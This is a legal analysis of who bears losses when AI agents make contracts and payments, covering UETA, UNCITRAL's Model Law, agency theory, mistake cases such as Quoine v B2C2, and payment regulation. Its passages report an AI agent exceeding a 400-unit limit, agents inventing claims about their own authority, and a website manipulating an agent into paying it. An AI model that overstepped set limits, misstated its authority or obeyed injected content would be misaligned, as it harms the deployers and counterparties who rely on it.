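Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against these claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail".

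The law's practical effect may be modest. No court had tested the autonomy defence, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, and a claimant must still prove every element of negligence. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text largely addresses this objection, because the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

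That list leaves courts with a difficult distinction to make. A retailer cannot argue that "the agent ordered the 4,000 units by itself", but it may be able to argue that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would order 4,000 units", which is almost the same argument. The law also applies to "harm" without limiting it to physical harm, so it can matter in a dispute about money. But it does not create a duty of care or change the economic loss rule, so the other buyer's claim for $5,000 would still fail.

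## Is a business or person bound by the deals its AI agent makes?

Tort law does not shift most of these losses from the party that bears them under contract law, so the retailer and the seller will mainly argue about whether the order for 4,000 units created a contract. In the United States, England and Singapore, two companies' computers can make a binding contract without anyone at either company knowing at the time. It is harder to decide whether a deployer is bound when its agent exceeds a limit the deployer set.

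### How a contract can form without anyone seeing it

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. Courts ask how a reasonable person on the other side would have understood each party's words and conduct, so private thoughts matter little. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to a car park. Lord Denning thought the owner had made its offer by setting the machine up ready to take customers' money, so no employee had to take part.

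An American court reasoned similarly in *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), where an insurer's computer reinstated a lapsed policy after the customer had killed a pedestrian. The court held the insurer to the reinstatement because a computer only follows the directions people give it. That reasoning fits an AI agent less well, since nobody directed the retailer's agent to order 4,000 units.

Most American states have a statute on the subject, based on the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. It defines an electronic agent broadly, as a program or other automated means that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Section 14 has three rules:

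- Electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what they did or what terms they reached.
- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract. For example, the individual may freely do something that they have reason to know will make the agent complete the deal.
- The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

The first rule covers the retailer's order if the seller's system accepted it automatically. The second could cover a shop agent that agrees to sell a customer a car for $1. Under either rule, a court can still set the deal aside for another reason, such as mistake, because Section 14 removes only the objection that no human intended to make that particular contract. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

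Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies in New York too, if a transaction affects interstate or foreign commerce. Under its clause on electronic agents in the U.S. Code, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

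The clause doesn't define when an action is attributable to someone. Another subsection of the same Act (U.S. Code, 2011) preserves other rules about people's rights and obligations, except those requiring paper and ink. A New York court would therefore have to use ordinary contract and agency law to decide whether the order was attributable to the retailer.

Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act 2010 has a rule much like the first rule in section 14. England has no equivalent statute, but in *Software Solutions Partners v HM Customs and Excise* (2007) a judge accepted that software could form insurance contracts automatically.

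### Whose act is it?

Attribution means treating an act by software as the legal act of a person or company. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record such as an order is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, for example a computer that a business has programmed to order goods when stock figures fall within certain parameters.

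The retailer could argue that the example does not fit, because 4,000 units lay outside the parameters it had set. The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming, in which case a 400-unit limit would have stopped the order. The seller has a better argument, because the retailer put its limit in an instruction that nothing in the ordering software enforced. The comment also generally makes whoever uses a tool responsible for the results.

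The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws foresaw software that learns from experience and acts autonomously. It suggested that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to reflect these abilities, but did not say how this should affect the deployer.

The newest rule is more direct. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, drafts model laws for countries to adopt, and it completed one on automated contracting in July 2024. The Model Law expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, meaning those that can respond differently to the same input, as AI agents do. Article 7, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for lawmakers, deals with attribution:

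1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, it applies between them. The rules of a marketplace that both have joined can contain such a procedure.
2. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. A court cannot refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law determines the legal consequences.

Rule 2 can be hard to apply when a provider runs the agent for someone else. The guide's test is who has the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is usual between the parties or in their trade. If a user asks a shopping agent for a phone and receives it, the purchase is most likely the user's, even though the provider operates the software. If a thief logs into the user's account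 and has the agent send a phone to another address, the same factors suggest that the purchase is the thief's.

Under rule 3, the retailer could not deny that the order for 4,000 units was its own merely because the quantity was unexpected. It might still avoid the deal under the law of mistake or the Model Law's separate provision on unexpected actions.

Countries have been slow to enact the model law. UNCITRAL (2026) lists six countries that enacted its model laws in 2025, but all of those laws were on other subjects. Its table tracking older model laws, updated in September, has no column for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026). In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius passed the *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which provides for contracts formed through "automated message systems". That term comes from a 2005 UNCITRAL convention, so the Act may follow the convention instead of the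 model law.

The Model Law could also spread indirectly. The Commonwealth's own Model Law on Digital Trade (2025) covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the Commonwealth law aims to help countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer laws. Businesses can also settle attribution by contract without waiting for a statute. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May.

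### The tool view and the agency view

The **tool view** treats an AI agent like a fax machine, so whatever it sends is its deployer's own act. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, though the Model Law does not displace agency law. Christopher Rivers similarly treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of its website. On this view, the retailer's private limit of 400 units does not affect the seller.

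Under the **agency view**, a court would treat the AI agent like a human purchasing agent, whose deals bind the principal only if the agent had authority to make them. **Actual authority** comes from the principal's instructions, including what they imply. **Apparent authority** comes from what the principal leads the other side to believe.

Riedl and Desai illustrate apparent authority with the example of a vice-president of operations whose title appears on a business card, an email signature and a purchase order. A seller may rely on these signs and hold the company to a large contract, even if the company never authorised it. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company let one of its directors act as managing director without appointing him to the post. He hired architects, and the company had to pay them.

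The other side's belief has to come from something the principal did, because agents cannot create their own authority by claiming to have it. Suppose the retailer's AI agent tells the seller that it may buy any quantity. On the agency view, the seller cannot rely on that message alone. On the tool view, the message counts as the retailer's own statement, so the seller has a much stronger case. The difference matters because AI agents sometimes invent facts about themselves, as Andon Labs found.

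A deployer can create apparent authority by giving its agent a business account or by paying for the agent's earlier orders. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not what legal authority it had. For example, a seller can tell from a valid login that a retailer lets its agent place orders, but not how many units the agent may order.

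The agency view is also hard to apply when the seller uses software, because apparent authority depends on a reasonable belief and nobody at the seller forms one in an automatic sale. A court would probably ask what a reasonable seller would have concluded from the information in its system, such as the retailer's past orders.

### Why software is not an agent in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) allows only a person to be a principal or an agent. Under section 1.04, a person can be a human being, a company or another entity, as long as it can hold rights and owe obligations. Software cannot, so it cannot be an agent. The section's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

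English law appears to be similar. The judge in *Software Solutions* said that only a person with a mind can be an agent in law, which excludes software, at least as courts have understood it so far. The tool view therefore describes current law better. The agency view is mostly an argument about how courts should treat more autonomous software. The Restatement's commentary leaves some room for that argument by describing what programs are "at present".

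A company that provides an AI agent can itself be its customer's legal agent. Stern and Greenwood consider this arrangement in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, where the provider uses AI to shop for the customer. What the AI does within the provider's authority then binds the customer. But the provider also owes the customer fiduciary duties, such as loyalty, so it has a reason to present itself as a mere supplier of software.

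In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a supplier of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. The case shows that a court may take this argument seriously, but it was about discrimination, so it is only a loose guide to who must pay for an AI agent's purchases.

### What scholars would borrow from agency law

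Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai would add loyalty to the user and disclosure of whom the agent represents, both taken from agency law. Disclosure protects sellers. If a human agent hides that they are buying for someone else, the seller can treat the agent as the buyer and sue them for the price. A restaurant that takes a booking from a reservation bot cannot sue the bot when nobody turns up, and it may not be able to find out who used it.

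Riedl and Desai think courts might treat companies that adopt these practices more favorably. But a user could not enforce a model's trained loyalty the way they could enforce a human agent's legal duty, so they would still need a claim against a company.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White went further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argued that courts could apply the rules on authority to programs without making them legal persons, and compared programs to slaves in Roman law, who could make contracts for their masters despite having no legal personality. The main advantage of this approach is that it would not bind a deployer when the other side had no good reason to think the deal was authorised. The mistake doctrine may already protect the deployer in many of those cases, so the advantage could be small.

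Other scholars draw different conclusions from agency law. Anat Lior (2020) compares the people behind an AI system to employers who answer for their employees' wrongs. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt is more doubtful about the comparison, because the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people can't interpret. Raji and Bashir include both in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles.

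A few scholars would make AI agents limited legal persons. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner, for example, would give them just enough legal capacity to make contracts for a principal. Ugo Pagallo has suggested reviving the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave use for trade. People who dealt with the slave could generally claim from the master only up to the value of the fund.

If the retailer's agent had a fund of $20,000 and the retailer owed nothing beyond it, the seller could recover $20,000 of its $64,800 loss and would bear the other $44,800. Sellers would need to check the fund before every large deal, and deployers would have a reason to keep it small. A business can already limit what it owes in a similar way by running the agent through a subsidiary with little money.

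### The 4,000 units under each view

Suppose the seller does not know about the 400-unit limit. Under the tool view, the order is the retailer's own act, so the retailer owes $192,000 and bears the $64,800 loss.

On the agency view, the agent had no actual authority to order more than 400 units, so the result depends on apparent authority. If the agent has already placed thirty large orders and the retailer has paid for all of them, the seller can reasonably believe that this one is also authorised, and the retailer again bears the loss. But if this is the agent's first order and the retailer has never bought more than 500 units of anything, a reasonable seller would check, and a seller that doesn't check bears the loss.

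The seller might still be able to make the retailer buy the 400 units it wanted, for $19,200. Under the older *Restatement of the Law Second, Agency* (1958), if an unauthorised contract differed from the authorised one only in amount, the other side could choose to hold the principal to the authorised amount.

Now suppose the retailer had emailed the seller beforehand to say that its agent could not order more than 400 units of a product without an employee's confirmation. On the agency view, the seller bears the loss on the surplus because it knew the agent lacked authority to order 4,000 units.

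The answer is less certain under the tool view. The email and the order are both the retailer's acts, and a buyer can change its mind, so strict attribution would leave the loss with the retailer. But a reasonable seller who had read the email would doubt that the retailer intended an unconfirmed order for 4,000 units, so a court would probably find no contract for the surplus. The retailer would have an even stronger case if both sides had agreed to the confirmation step, because the Model Law gives priority to an agreed procedure.

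| Who bears the $64,800 | Seller does not know the limit | Seller knows the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool view | Retailer | Retailer on strict attribution, but probably the seller once a court considers the email |
| Agency view | Retailer if the agent had apparent authority, otherwise the seller | Seller |

The two views differ most when the seller did not know about the limit but should have been suspicious. On the agency view, the seller normally has to prove that the agent had authority. On the tool view, the retailer is bound unless it proves a reason to escape the contract, such as mistake. The burden of proof could decide the case if both companies' systems acted automatically and left little evidence of what anyone thought.

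The retailer also loses its defence if it finds out about the order and sells the surplus anyway. By doing so it **ratifies** the deal, which means it adopts the deal afterwards as if it had authorised it. It cannot ratify only the profitable part. To avoid ratifying the deal, it should promptly tell the seller that it rejects the extra 3,600 units, and it should not sell them.

Similarly, a consumer who has a chance to correct their agent's purchase and chooses not to has arguably adopted it, according to Stern and Greenwood.

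### Nobody to sue for exceeding authority

A human agent who exceeds their authority can owe money to the principal or to the other party to the deal. The principal can claim for the breach of its instructions. The other party can claim because an agent implicitly promises that they have the authority they appear to have, a promise lawyers call a **warranty of authority**. Riedl and Desai explain that this promise means the other party does not have to verify the agent's authority.

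Agents may be liable even for an honest mistake about their authority. In the English case *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent agreed to lease a farm to a tenant for twelve and a half years, wrongly believing that the owner had authorised it. The owner refused to grant the lease, and the tenant recovered his losses from the agent's estate.

If the retailer had used an independent human buyer, the $64,800 loss could have moved again:

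| Situation | Who first bears the loss | Claim against a human agent | Claim against an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had apparent authority | Retailer | Retailer can claim for breach of instructions | None |
| The agent had no apparent authority, and the seller did not know the limit | Seller | Seller can claim for breach of the warranty | None |
| The seller knew the limit | Seller | None, because the seller knew the agent had no authority | None |

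The lost claim may be worth less than $64,800, because few employees could pay that much and an employer is more likely to dismiss a careless buyer than to sue them. An independent purchasing firm is a better defendant, because it may have insurance and a reputation to protect. A person who could lose their job or savings also has a reason to check an order for an extra zero. An AI agent has neither, so any similar incentive has to apply to a company that can change the software or check its orders.

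The provider is the most obvious substitute for the missing human agent, but a provider that only supplies software has not promised the seller that the AI agent has authority to buy anything. The provider may have made promises to the retailer, and UNCITRAL's Model Law preserves any claim based on them. Whether the retailer can recover the $64,800 then depends largely on its contract with the provider.

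## Can a deal made by mistake be undone?

If the order for 4,000 units counts as the retailer's own act, the retailer can still argue that it made the contract by mistake. Courts accept this argument only in narrow circumstances, because sellers need to be able to rely on orders. The most relevant kind is **unilateral mistake**, in which one side makes an error and the other side knows or, in some legal systems, should have known.

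### Ordinary pricing errors

In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The trade normally priced skins by the piece, and the two sides had done the same in their earlier negotiations. The judge held that the buyer could not reasonably have thought the sellers meant the offer, so the sellers did not have to deliver.

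A deal made by mistake can be undone even when a computer accepted the order. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 each. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the website confirmed the orders automatically. The Court of Appeal decided that the buyers had no contract because they had known the price was wrong.

The case is equally easy when an agent accepts $1 for a Tesla Cybertruck, as one of Andon Labs' shop agents did. A 30% discount is harder to judge, since shops often sell goods cheaply on purpose.

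In England and Singapore, the mistake normally has to be about a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought oats that he thought were old, but the farmer was selling new ones. The trainer could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that he thought it promised old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that he thought the oats were old.

So the reason for an AI agent's wrong order matters. If the retailer says 400 and the agent orders 4,000, the error is about quantity, which is a term of the contract. If the retailer tells the agent to order enough for Christmas and the agent forecasts ten times the real demand, the error is about demand, which isn't a term. The retailer would probably have to honour that order even if the seller guessed what had happened.

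Legal systems also differ on what the other side must have known. English courts generally require actual knowledge of the mistake. In Singapore, actual knowledge makes the contract void, as if it never existed. If the other side should have known but didn't, the contract is at most voidable, and only if that side also acted unconscionably. A voidable contract stands until the mistaken party cancels it.

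American law is more generous to the party that made the mistake. A party that was seriously mistaken about a basic assumption behind the deal can usually cancel if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. In *Donovan v RRL* (2001), a newspaper advertised a dealer's used Jaguar at $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's Supreme Court let the dealer cancel the sale even though the customer had no reason to suspect an error.

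### Quoine v B2C2

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, is the leading case on mistaken deals between two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and no warning appeared because the relevant alert was off.

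Over the next six days, the old orders ran out. On the night of 19 April, Quoine's system flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, accepting the remaining offers until it reached those of B2C2, a trading firm.

B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program could keep running if it found too few offers. The fallback was about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the two customers owed about 3,000 bitcoin but had only 13.5 in its account.

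Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not properly told users about this new term. In the majority's view, the term would not have helped Quoine anyway, because B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price Boonen had set.

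Quoine's remaining defence was that its two customers had mistakenly believed they were trading near the market price. Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades. Even if it had been, B2C2 did not have the knowledge of the mistake that the defence requires.

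No person at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority considered what the programmer had known when writing the program, and what he or anyone running it had learned before the trades. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. When he saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The contracts already existed by then, so his realisation came too late to affect them, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

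Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have used the court's more flexible powers in equity to let Quoine reverse the trades. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, and Boonen's email showed that Boonen himself had seen this.

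Lord Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not think that people who trade through them accept the results of every obvious breakdown. He also did not treat Quoine's carelessness as decisive, because the same trades could have happened without anyone being at fault, for example if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the pricing program.

### Applying the two tests to language models

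The majority's test worked for B2C2's program because the program always produced the same output from the same input, so Boonen's reasons for choosing 10 bitcoin explained the trades. IMDA doubts that the test would work for AI agents, which can make choices that no programmer or user considered.

It is unclear whether the model developer, the provider or the deployer would count as the programmer, and probably none of them thought about the particular deal. If a court looks for a person who knew of the other side's mistake and finds none, the mistake will almost never matter. A business would then be better off letting software accept suspicious orders than employing a clerk, who might notice the error.

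The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had raised a similar objection to the trial judgment in *Quoine*. On appeal, the majority replied that a programmer only needs to foresee the type of mistake, not the exact one. That reply works when someone sets out to exploit errors. For example, a user who tells a shopping agent to find prices 95% below normal and buy before the shop notices has the relevant knowledge, even if the user never sees the offers.

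A seller's agent might write in its log that an order is probably a mistake and accept it anyway. If no person knew of the mistake, the majority's test seems to protect the seller. A court could treat the log as evidence of what the seller knew, though such logs are not always reliable. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

Lord Mance's test avoids this problem, because a court can apply it without finding a person who planned the deal. But, as IMDA points out, it would make businesses less certain which contracts will stand. A price 250 times the market rate is obviously wrong, but a price 40% below the market rate could be an error or a clearance sale. The mistaken party could also wait to see whether the market moved in its favour before complaining.

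Reversing one deal can also disrupt others. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance would let a court refuse to reverse a trade if doing so would harm an innocent third party, but nobody argued that it would here. If agents resell goods within seconds, that safeguard could leave the mistaken party with no remedy before anyone notices the error. Even so, his test is a better starting point for AI agents, especially if courts reserve it for errors as obvious as the one in *Quoine*.

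### Legislation on errors in automated deals

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which appears in Colorado law as the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2002), covers errors in electronic messages between the parties. The official comment has an example much like the retailer's, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets but its computer system changes the number to 1,000. There are three rules:

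- If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can cancel the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it too.
- An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it.
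- Otherwise, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

The rule for individuals protects a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 and sees no confirmation page, but not one whose AI agent orders ten, because the shopper did not make the error. That shopper has to rely on the law of mistake, though they may be able to dispute the card payment. The retailer also has to rely on the law of mistake, unless it and the seller had agreed on a checking procedure that the seller ignored.

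Article 8, an optional provision of UNCITRAL's (2025) Model Law on Automated Contracting, covers an AI agent's own errors. The seller could not rely on the order if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it. This is closer to Lord Mance's approach than to the majority's, because a court can consider what a reasonable seller would have known when the order arrived. The rule can apply even if the seller did not act unconscionably.

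The seller might argue that the retailer should have expected the order because everyone knows agents make mistakes. But, as in negligence, if that general knowledge were enough, almost every mistake would count as expected, and the test would rarely distinguish one case from another. UNCITRAL's guide treats information about how a system works as relevant, but not necessarily decisive if the user would not readily understand it.

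The parties can also agree on a different rule. Under one version of the draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, a business can reject any action by its agent that departs from the limits it set in accordance with the contract, if it promptly tells the other side. The retailer could then reject the order even if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. IMDA suggests that a company whose staff check its agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to reverse them within that week. A seller would probably charge for this right, because the buyer could also use it when the market price fell.

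### Does an order ten times too large put the seller on notice?

A seller who knows the market can spot a wildly wrong price, but must know the buyer to spot a wrong quantity. $48 is an ordinary price and plenty of businesses need 4,000 units, so if this is the retailer's first order, the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the retailer has bought 400 units every month for two years, a careful salesperson would probably call to check. Even then, the retailer might be opening new shops, so the size of the order alone does not prove that the seller knew it was a mistake.

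If the seller's software accepted the order within a second, the retailer has almost no case under the majority's test in *Quoine*. Whoever set up the software to accept any order the warehouse could fill knew that some customers do want 4,000 units. The retailer would have a much better case if an employee saw the order waiting, recognised the error and let the software accept it. If an employee first sees the order the next morning, that is too late to help the retailer, even if the goods are still in the warehouse.

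The results below assume that the retailer told its agent to buy 400 units, could not reasonably have expected it to order 4,000, and had not taken on the risk of such an error.

| | An employee of the seller knew before acceptance | Nobody knew, but a reasonable seller would have | A reasonable seller would not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | No contract | Contract probably stands | Contract stands |
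| Singapore | No contract | Contract stands unless the seller acted unconscionably | Contract stands |
| United States | Retailer can cancel | Retailer can cancel | Contract stands unless enforcing it would be unconscionable |
| Article 8 of the Model Law | Seller cannot rely on the order | Seller cannot rely on the order | Seller can rely on the order |

An American seller would argue that the retailer bore the risk of the mistake. A party can bear that risk if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway, or if a court thinks it reasonable to assign the risk to that party. The retailer's clear instruction helps its case, but the missing limit in its ordering software does not.

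If the retailer succeeds, the seller bears the $64,800 loss instead. The retailer normally also loses its contract for the 400 units it wanted and has to order them again.

### Clearly erroneous trades on stock exchanges

American stock exchanges have rules for cancelling **clearly erroneous** trades. The exchange looks mainly at how far the price was from a reference price, such as that of the last sale, so nobody has to prove what the other side knew. Buyers may resell their shares within seconds, so they cannot wait for a court to decide what a reasonable trader would have thought.

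The exchanges made these rules more predictable after a sudden crash in May 2010, when some shares briefly sold for a cent. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash, but traders had not known that threshold in advance.

By 2012, exchanges could generally cancel a trade in a single stock during normal hours if its price was off by at least 10% for shares costing up to $25, 5% for those costing up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. If an event affected 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%. Exchanges have since added price bands, which block many such trades before they happen.

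### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. Orders that reached the eighth server activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Because the code had been changed since then, the function no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough shares.

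Knight received 212 customer orders that triggered the fault. The server responded by sending millions of orders to the market, which resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight plainly had not meant to trade on this scale, but the exchanges cancelled only trades in six stocks that were made at prices at least 30% away from the opening price. Most of Knight's trades stood because their prices were within that threshold and the rule did not cover mistakes about quantity. The retailer's order would stand under a similar rule, because the agent paid an ordinary price for far too many units.

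Knight's mistake also affected traders who had nothing to do with it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The SEC found that some people got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. A trader who paid 8% too much could not have the trade cancelled.

### Limits before an order goes out

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, after that year's crash. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to stop mistaken orders before they reach the market. The controls must also block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. Each broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

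Knight had limits, but no software enforced the most important one, a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. Orders continued after the account passed that amount. Staff had to monitor the firm's positions on a system that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. No software enforced the retailer's limit of 400 units either.

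Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). This was small compared with its trading loss, and the risk of such a loss should already have given Knight enough reason to install working limits. The rule is more useful for protecting other traders, whose losses a broker might otherwise ignore. It applies only to brokers and dealers in securities, so a retailer can let an AI agent place orders without any such limit.

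## Who pays when a shopping agent buys the wrong thing?

A shopper whose agent buys the wrong thing will usually ask the shop for a refund rather than go to court to argue about the law of mistake. If the shop refuses, they will ask their bank or card company to reverse the payment. Whether that works depends largely on how the agent paid.

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a water filter that fits their fridge, and lets it spend up to $60 without asking again. The agent spends $55 on a filter for a different fridge. The shop described the filter correctly, sends what the agent ordered and does not accept returns.

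### Bank transfers in the United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, Regulation E, cover electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The bank must refund most of an unauthorised payment. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing the theft loses at most $50. One who reports it later can lose up to $500, or more if they also ignore their bank statement for over 60 days. Many banks promise more than the law requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

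The payment for the wrong filter was probably authorised. Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised only if somebody else made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by anyone the customer gave a card, password or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, for example, the customer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker with such access exceeds the authority the customer gave them.

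A user who gives an agent their login details is in much the same position. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that the law presumes such a payment is authorised even if the agent went beyond what the user intended. The $60 limit therefore makes no difference to the bank, and if the agent had paid $120 for the right filter, the user would bear that loss too.

The user could object that the exclusion covers a "person", which software is not, but this probably doesn't help. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the payment. If the provider made the payment, the user gave the provider access.

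Two law firms disagree about how settled the law is, but both expect the user to bear the loss under the current wording of Regulation E. Goodwin considers the question largely settled between users and their banks. FBT Gibbons says the regulation has no category for a user who authorised the agent's access but not the particular purchase, and that no regulator has addressed this gap.

It is harder to decide who pays when someone manipulates the agent. If a thief tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it, the payment is unauthorised. But when a dishonest website tricks an agent into paying it, the website never gets the password, and the agent sends the money with the user's permission to make payments. A bank could argue that the user authorised the payment, although the user is as much a victim of fraud as the customer whose password was stolen.

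Regulation E does not protect businesses. Their transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted. If a bank acts in good faith and follows a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A retailer that had wired $192,000 for 4,000 units would therefore have little chance of recovering the money from its bank.

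### Credit cards in the United States

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so a cardholder who privately limited what that person could buy may still be liable for a purchase outside that limit.

In *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card only for certain flights, but he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. A federal appeals court made the company pay because giving him the card had led fuel sellers to believe he could use it. A shop that receives valid card details from an agent can make a similar argument, and it can't know that the user wanted a different product.

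Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The shop delivered the filter as agreed, so the user would have to show that they did not accept it, for example by sending it back unopened. That argument is weak too, because state law decides what counts as acceptance, and a buyer normally has no right to reject goods that match the order.

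In practice, the user may still get the money back. Goodwin warns that a user who simply dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to describe the problem as a failure of acceptance or delivery. The issuer then has to investigate, but few merchants will spend an hour gathering evidence to save $55. If the issuer sides with the user, the merchant usually bears the loss.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

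Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund a payment by the end of the next business day if the customer did not consent to it. When a thief uses a stolen card, the customer usually bears no more than £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU. The bank owes no such refund for a payment the customer approved, even if the goods turn out to be useless to them.

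A customer can consent to a series of payments in advance, but it is unclear how far that consent covers payments made by an AI agent. After a roundtable in August, the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reported that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to software.

European rules also make it difficult for an agent to pay without the customer's involvement. **Strong customer authentication** generally requires two kinds of proof that the payer is present, such as a phone they own and their fingerprint. For an online payment, the proof must be tied to a specific amount and recipient. Pinsent Masons lists this requirement among the problems that agents create for retailers and payment companies.

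Some banks and shops have found a way to meet it. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making real purchases in Europe on cardholders' instructions. More than 30 card issuers and four merchants took part, and cardholders proved their identity with Visa's passkeys, according to the newsletter TinyFish.

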